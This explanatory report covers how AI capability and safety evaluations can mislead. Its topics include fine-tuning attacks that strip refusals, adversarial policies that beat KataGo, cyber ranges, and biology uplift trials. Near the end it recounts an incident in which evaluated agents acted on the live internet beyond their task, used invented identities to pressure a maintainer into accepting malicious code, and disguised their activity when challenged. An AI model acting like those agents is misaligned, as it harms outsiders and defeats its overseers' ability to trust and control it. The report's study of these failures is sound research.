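They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved versions at several stages of unlearning and added one version that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks used prompts, and the other six tampered with the model by fine-tuning it, deleting its less important weights, or changing its activations (the intermediate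 numbers it computes while processing text).

The table shows accuracy on WMDP Bio, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, for the original model and four of the methods. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
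| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After representation rerouting, the model seemed to have almost no knowledge of the subject. The best prompt attack recovered only 2 points, while tampering recovered 40. Most of the knowledge was still in the model, and an evaluator who tried only prompts would have missed it. For six of the eight methods, a single training step recovered more than 25 points. The tamper attack resistance method held up best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

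Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks could achieve. Che and colleagues tried two kinds of fine-tuning on biology texts, and the better of the two did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a prompt attack from AISI that most of the research team had not seen on 60 of the 65 models.

Other kinds of tampering better predicted which models would be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Deleting weights, changing activations, and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to work best on the models that were weakest against prompt attacks. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the worst prompt attack on each model. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. This raised the share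 of variation between models that the predictions accounted for from about 59% to 69%. The improvement was useful but modest, partly because the prompt attacks already predicted each other well.

The evidence is weaker for refusals than for unlearned knowledge. In a separate test on nine versions of the same Llama model, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts. Nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between tampering and the standard prompt attacks, though tampering did correlate well with a proprietary attack carried out over several turns of conversation.

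The predictions also transferred better to new attacks than to new tasks. When Che and colleagues switched to AISI's biology test, most tampering results added little to what they could predict from the models' ordinary WMDP scores.

A developer of a closed model could still use this approach. If its model stays below a threshold after serious fine-tuning, an unknown jailbreak is unlikely to push it over. But AISI's attack did better than fine-tuning on five models, so fine-tuning doesn't set a firm upper limit. All the evidence also comes from versions of one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

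### Can a model resist retraining?

If developers could make refusals hard to remove, tests of the released version would be more informative. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had modified to strengthen their safeguards. It used nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some that imitated ordinary customisation, and tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, since an attack that fails with one setting may succeed with another.

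They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 on the scale developed by Souly and colleagues, and kept only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, a model that retraining has broken can look dangerous. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B only to maximize the harmfulness rating cut its general knowledge score from 59% to 18%. That model would comply with an attacker's requests, but its answers probably wouldn't be useful.

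Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model's harmfulness rating above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened the safeguards, so a company that customises a model may accidentally remove some of the model's protection. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion gave similar results.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. Some worked against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. For example, with one defence, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after that attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. But someone with the weights has no reason to use so little harmful data.

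These ratings don't show whether the answers are correct or whether retraining added any dangerous skill. The gpt-oss study covers this, and its results suggest that removing refusals is much easier than making a model better at a hard task.

Casper and colleagues reach a similar view of current defences. Developers often report that their defences survive thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best last only a few hundred when other researchers attack them. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data looks more promising, at least in biology. But the model may still answer dangerous questions when given the relevant textbook or paper, so this protection is weaker for models that can search the web.

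For now, a developer should assume that attackers will be able to remove a model's refusals once its weights are published. The developer therefore has to test a retrained version of the model, with tools, before release.

### Risk created by several models

Evaluators who test a retrained model can still miss part of the danger if they consider only one model at a time. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that the outputs of a well-protected model can help someone train a more dangerous open-weight model.

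Applying a threshold to each model separately would miss this. Suppose an open-weight model scores 42% after its developer's best attempt at malicious fine-tuning, against a threshold of 50%. A year later, another company releases a much stronger closed model whose safeguards block every harmful request. If an attacker can use the closed model to raise the open-weight model's score to 53%, the open-weight model crosses the threshold even though both companies tested their models properly. By then its developer could not withdraw the weights. The closed model's developer could still restrict access, but would first have to test how much its model adds to the models an attacker can already use.

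## What do defeats of superhuman Go programs show about measured capability?

An opponent who wants a model to fail lowers its score, unlike jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning, which raise it. Some of the most thorough evidence of this effect comes from the board game Go, where a program far stronger than any human professional lost almost every game to an opponent that had learned to exploit one weakness. Go programs are harmless, but these experiments show how far a score can fall when someone has studied the system and is trying to beat it.

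### How KataGo came to be called superhuman

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Open-source programs followed, and KataGo, developed by the computer scientist David Wu, became the strongest of them.

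KataGo learned through self-play, meaning millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

KataGo's superhuman rating is an indirect estimate. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) started with an older program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which put it about 400 points above that player on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. They then used results of games between programs to estimate KataGo's rating. Without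 search, its rating was about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits of search, it was about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human.

This chain assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This normally holds for strong Go players, and a gap of more than 600 points leaves plenty of room for error. But no player in the chain had trained specifically to beat KataGo.

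### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent, which they call an adversary. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output but had no access to the weights. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the adversary, a much smaller network, played about a million games against it. The adversary began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

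The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass and end the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. In the discussion of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one critic objected that KataGo would have won under the rules that people use. When Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

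"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes a second adversary, trained against the patched program, that won by capturing stones. It beat the unpatched KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, far more search than KataGo needs for superhuman play. Training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and an earlier version trained with 7.6% won 94% of games against the patched program. KataGo's results improved only slowly with more search. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

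The same adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, so no single rating scale can account for all three results. KataGo's rating predicts its results against ordinary opponents very well, but it is off by thousands of points against this adversary.

### The encircled group

The adversary starts with a small living group inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that form a ring, and the adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere instead of defending, and typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or two before it loses the whole ring.

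Wu gave a likely explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the attack. In each layer of KataGo's network, information can travel only between neighbouring points, so a simple way to count the empty points next to a group is to pass running totals from stone to stone. This gives the right answer for a group that branches like a tree, but in a closed ring the totals can circulate and include the same points more than once. Editing the position to break the ring often corrects the misjudgement. Large rings probably come up in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so self-play provided little training signal for a better method.

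Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A human who won even 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250 players.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

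### Three defences, and new attacks on each

From December 2022, KataGo's training included a small share of games that started from ring positions. This worked against the existing adversary, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

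In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences by training new adversaries against each. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the adversary. The other was a new program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can connect distant points directly.

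| Defence | Program's search (visits) | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, up to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, up to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, up to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
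| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure for the last attack is high because Tseng and colleagues had trained the transformer program only briefly, and because the adversary's total includes all its earlier training against KataGo. Adapting the adversary to the transformer program took less computing power than training that program had.

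All but one of these attacks used a ring. The exception, which won 91% of its games, gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stops it from recapturing. The transformer's defeat also suggests that how information travels through KataGo's network isn't the main cause of the ring problem. A shortage of ring positions in self-play seems more likely. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of this work, pointed out that ring positions vary in a huge number of ways, such as the size of the ring and the state of the group inside it. Learning to handle some of them doesn't seem to teach the network to handle the rest.

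The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But in the nine-round training, producing the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, and the resulting program was weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo.

A later program tested against old attacks may look safer than it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two types of network and cuts the original ring adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. But the study did not test other adversaries, and the pure transformer had lost only 2.5% of games to that same adversary before Tseng and colleagues trained a new one. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found a similar problem outside Go. It tried 432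 versions of one attack on six defences, and the most effective versions were mostly different for each defence.

Self-play in other games has not produced robust programs either. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker who could remove some of a program's legal moves did far more damage by choosing them carefully than by choosing them at random, and 4.8 times as much in the largest poker game tested. No Go player has this power, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary play.

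### Is such a program superhuman?

The LessWrong post argued that KataGo isn't superhuman, since a human who knows the trick can beat it. One commenter objected that the credit belongs to the computer that found the trick, after using 7% to 14% of KataGo's training budget. The commenter doubted that someone who found a flaw in the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's play by querying a simulation of him millions of times would really have beaten him. The post's author compared this to ordinary match preparation, in which players use computers to look for weaknesses in an opponent's favourite openings and still get credit for the win.

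The comparison with match preparation seems right for Pelrine's games, because he had to understand the strategy and apply it to new positions on his own. But the post's title is too strong. KataGo still beats any human who plays normally, and someone who wants the best move in an ordinary position should trust it over a professional.

Wu, quoted in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research, now says "typically superhuman". Either phrase is more accurate than "superhuman" alone, because it shows which test the program passed.

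Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. A program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently get a much better result by taking over some of its decisions, even when an observer who knows everything about the game chooses which ones. KataGo fails even when that person is an amateur, because an amateur would capture the small group inside the ring.

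### How the test sets the date of a milestone

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Language models have now passed it. In a May 2026 study, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a carefully written character (Popular AI, 2026, *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*). GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 also passed versions of the test.

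Several well-known forecasts require an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to make the machine fail. The forecasting platform Metaculus includes one in its definition of general AI. According to Longterm Wiki, the test lasts two hours, people can send images and audio, and the judges must ask hard questions that favour the humans and try to unmask the computer. In July 2026, the Metaculus question on when general AI will arrive was still open, with an estimate of November 2030. A separate question on "weakly general" AI, which has easier requirements, had an estimate of September 2027.

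Part of the gap exists because the harder question also requires robotic abilities. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers only the conversation, and as of October 2025 forecasters expected AI to pass that test in May 2029. So whether AI has already passed the Turing test or will need a few more years depends on the judges.

Money and reputations also depend on how the Turing test is defined. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a long-standing bet with the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a demanding version of the test by the end of 2029. In November 2025, two prediction markets listed on *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* put the chance of this at 52% and 55%. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on when human-level AI will arrive, defines it using a high-quality adversarial Turing test and was still open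 in May 2026. A milestone tied to a particular event can become impossible to judge. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, which depended on a Turing test contest, was resolved as "ambiguous".

A harder test isn't always better. The ordinary Turing test is more relevant to online fraud, because most victims don't spend two hours trying to expose the person they are talking to. The adversarial version better indicates whether AI could fool a trained investigator.

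### The ceiling and the floor

A model's score can also fall well below its best when nobody is working against it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. There are 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and calculated two scores for every family:

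- The **ceiling** is the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 tries, four at each version.
- The **floor** is the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. Their ceiling was 100%, but their floor averaged 86%. Small differences in ordinary accuracy became large ones at the floor:

| Model | Right on one try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
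|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. Its floor is much higher than that because its errors are concentrated in a few questions. It gets about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time and almost never misses the others. An ordinary user will rarely meet those questions, but an opponent who knows them can make Astra fail at will, much as a Go player can beat a superhuman program by building a ring.

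Other results also resemble those from Go. Models that solve three versions of a question often fail the fourth, and different models tend to fail the same version. In one family, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong. Longer reasoning raises a model's floor but hardly affects its ceiling, and more search has the same effect on KataGo. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the floor rose from 35% to 68%. However, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, and longer reasoning helped much less with those.

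These figures overstate how unreliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had gotten wrong. Humans make mistakes too, and a single person was right only 91% of the time on the original question in each family. If errors were independent, someone with that accuracy on every version would get all four right only about 68% of the time, with one try at each. Nobody measured how often people get all four right, so the study doesn't show that they do so more often than the best models.

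Refusals can also lower the floor. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of the time, on harmless questions, but this lowered its floor by more than four points. A low floor can therefore result from overcautious safeguards as well as missing ability.

### Could defenders exploit a dangerous model in the same way?

It is tempting to conclude from Go that even a very capable AI system would have some weakness that people could use to stop it. It probably would, but finding the weakness in time is another matter. The adversary's success depended heavily on access to the program it was playing:

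| Preparation | Program faced | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a frozen copy | KataGo, 2022 | 97.3% |
| The same training, with no access to the new opponent | Leela Zero | 6.1% |
| The same training, with no access to the new opponent | ELF OpenGo | 3.5% |
| The same training, after KataGo's developers had responded | KataGo, 2023 | 0 of 50 games |
| More training, against a copy of the new version | KataGo, 2023 | 47% |

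A defender in a real emergency may have no copy of the system and no chance to play a million practice games. The system could also change its approach after a setback, while KataGo's network was the same in every game. Defenders have better prospects if they start early. Developers have copies of their own models, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Pelrine's games show that people can use a weakness without a computer once someone has found it. But an attacker who retrains the model may remove the weakness without knowing it was there.

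The opponent also needs a chance to act. In Go, the adversary plays every other move, so it can steer the game towards a ring. When a model explains a laboratory procedure to someone who wants to make a weapon, no defender takes part in the conversation. Cyberattacks are closer to Go because defenders control the network the model is attacking.

A defender with a reliable exploit may still fail to stop an attacker who can try many times. KataGo still won 2.7% of its games against the adversary. If each game were an independent attack by KataGo, and one success were enough to do the damage, 100 attacks would have about a 94% chance of at least one success.

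When someone misusing a model can retry and recognise a good result, the model's best performance is therefore the relevant measure, and poor worst-case performance gives little protection. Reliability matters more to an attacker who has only one chance. A threshold test that included an opponent as well prepared as the Go adversary would understate the danger the model poses to anyone less prepared.

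The Go results apply more directly to AI systems used for protection, such as classifiers that screen requests or monitors that watch other models. Attackers can look for inputs on which such a system fails, so its average accuracy can be as misleading as KataGo's rating. Boundary Point Jailbreaking found such inputs for Anthropic's classifiers.

Developers are trying to improve safeguards with the same kind of arms race that Tseng and colleagues used. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI describes training an attacking model against a varied group of defending models, so that each side has to keep finding better methods. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 resists a broad range of attacks well, but that robustness "remains far from solved". Gleave predicted in 2024 that if researchers could not fix the problem in Go, they were unlikely to fix jailbreaks soon. He has been right that jailbreaks would persist,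 though finding one for the best-protected models now takes far more work.

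## Do tests in simplified settings overstate the danger?

Most tests of dangerous capability leave out much of what makes the harm difficult to cause. A model attacking a practice network usually faces no security staff, and a model answering virology questions doesn't have to do practical lab work such as keeping cells alive. Such tests probably overstate what a model could do to a well-guarded company, and they have overstated how much models help novices in a laboratory. These tests are more accurate for attacks on poorly defended networks, and may understate the danger there, because real attackers can choose their targets and add their own skills.

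### Practice networks with nobody on guard

Capture-the-flag exercises test particular hacking skills in isolation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises. No model could solve exercises at that level before April 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release.

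A real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can manage the whole sequence, evaluators build simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's range "The Last Ones" tests a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

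A later version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners, completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. The later version also completed AISI's second range, which includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished that range, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, not the industrial part.

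Neither network had human defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network.

Defenders could greatly lower the score, because a long attack gives them many chances to notice and stop it. Suppose they have a 5% chance of stopping it at each of the 32 steps. The chance that they never stop it is 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that takes over the undefended network in 60% of attempts would then succeed in only about 12%. If the defenders' chance per step were 1%, the model would still succeed about 43% of the time.

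These detection rates are invented, and we can't get real ones from the existing tests. A model that isn't penalized for setting off alarms has no reason to avoid them, so counting the alarms in AISI's records would probably overstate how often a more careful attack would fail.

AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Nobody seems to have published a test of a leading model against a live security team, so we don't know how much such a team would reduce a model's success. The closest evidence is the tests of Astra against fixed protections, which had mixed results and did not include people who could notice an attack and change the defences.

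### How much did Mythos Preview help in practice?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares Mythos' test scores with what happened when companies used it. The answer differs between finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit that uses it, two skills that a cyberattack needs.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Only one of the benchmarks focused on defence, and one of the others switched off the target software's standard protections. The index is therefore good evidence of a jump in skill, but it doesn't show how often real attacks would succeed.

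No benchmark for finding flaws was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The new model may not account for all of this increase, because Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million of credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on searching.

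The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. By contrast, Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that the latest models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

The two results are compatible because curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that its main advantages over earlier models are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Those advantages save human time, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

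### Biology on a screen

The leading model at the time of publication scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence. If these scores translated directly into practical help, a novice with a model should be able to work at the level of an expert.

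In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can use this ability. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with models and with only the internet. The other 47 had science and programming experience, and each typically did one long task under one of those conditions.

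Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Safeguards did little to hinder them, since about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

However, the models often did better alone than with a novice, so a participant who only passed on a model's answers would also have shown a large uplift. The study is good evidence that novices can get expert-level answers from a model, but it doesn't test whether they could act on those answers in a laboratory.

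Trials in which people write attack plans are closer to the real threat than simplified tests are, and they have found less benefit from AI. Two early trials, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by the research organisation RAND, found no statistically significant benefit from 2023 models.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial at Amazon that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants had at most some college education in the relevant subject. One group planned with a model and another with only a search engine. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second, which separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing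 which group had written them.

The experts rated instructions in some plans written with the model as expert-level. But the trial confirmed a material benefit over public tools only for radiological weapons. An expert-level answer therefore doesn't establish uplift on its own, because someone using a search engine may produce an equally good plan, or the plan may fail at a step where the model's answer didn't help.

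A small trial can also give false reassurance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Ten novices used each one for five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, without doing any laboratory work. The difference between the groups wasn't significant, and the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because no group worked without a model. Two models that both helped a lot could produce the same result.

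### Biology in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, while the other had only the internet. Both had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that imitated parts of the process of making a virus from a genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

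The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with models did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without. This was far below what almost everyone had expected:

| | Completed with internet only | Completed with models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
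| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The result rules out a very large benefit but little else. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

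Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, versus 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

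One popular explanation for the poor results is that the tasks require tacit knowledge, which a text conversation can't easily teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But the models also gave bad advice, so tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain the results.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them. Making these choices needs only a computer, so it should have suited the models. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces. Many of them had also asked for wrong ones, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded.

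Of the 29 people who reached the hands-on stage with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If 56 people had done so, the same number of successes would have been a rate of 21%, so the hands-on work was less of an obstacle than it first seemed. But 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

Models in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, and they handle badly worded questions better. The same trial would probably show more uplift today, but nobody has published a repeat.

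### What the trials leave out

The laboratory trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. Completing every task would therefore not show that someone could set up a laboratory and carry out the whole process alone.

The test was harder than a real attack in other ways. Participants had at most 156 hours, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help, whereas an attacker might work for years or recruit a biologist. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% never sent them a photograph of their work. However, making people use AI more may not be enough, because those who used it most were no more successful at growing cells.

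In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. A trial measures the model and its user together, and many users are slow to learn what a new model can do. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running.

Most of these trials also use novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can now run some biological design work themselves, which lets experts test far more designs than before. A trial could find no benefit to novices even if experts benefit in this way. Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

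A large uplift in the laboratory may not raise the risk of an attack by the same amount. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The forecast gives a sense of scale, but it is a judgement made partly by the same kinds of people who overestimated success rates in an earlier trial.

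### Attackers can choose easy targets

The case against simplified tests is weaker when the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies have networks as weak as AISI's range, and the other 950 are impossible to break into. A model would score 0% in a realistic test on a typical company's network. But if it succeeds against 60% of the weak networks, an attacker who used it on all 1,000 companies would take over about 30. A test on the undefended range would have predicted this danger much better than the realistic test.

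The ranges also leave out human skill, because the models work alone. A criminal group could use a model for the parts it does well and have an experienced hacker do the rest. The hacker could also step in when the model gets stuck, as happened to the first version of Mythos Preview on the industrial range. Adding a person doesn't always help, since the novices working with models did worse than the models alone, but a skilled attacker should know when to let the model work alone.

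An attacker can also wait for open-weight models to catch up. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models perform about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that holds for cyber ranges, open-weight models would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. An attacker could use them against small organisations without a security team, and an undefended range is a reasonable stand-in for those networks.

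### When a test reached real people

Some attempts at realism have put outsiders at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs in total. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability. Both choices were common in such tests.

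In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. By AISI's count, Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are a poor guide to other situations, partly because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

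Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to solve the range, and AISI's instructions were sometimes faulty, which led agents to believe that the range couldn't be solved within the intended limits. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, since some agents did the same with correct ones. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people were real.

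AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July. Within about an hour of the alert, they ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI also stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. General security monitoring caught the problem, but only after three days, because AISI wasn't monitoring the evaluation itself while it ran.

OpenAI described its model's part in these events and a separate incident on 29 July, during a capture-the-flag test with Irregular. According to CyberScoop, the company said it would review how outside organisations test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

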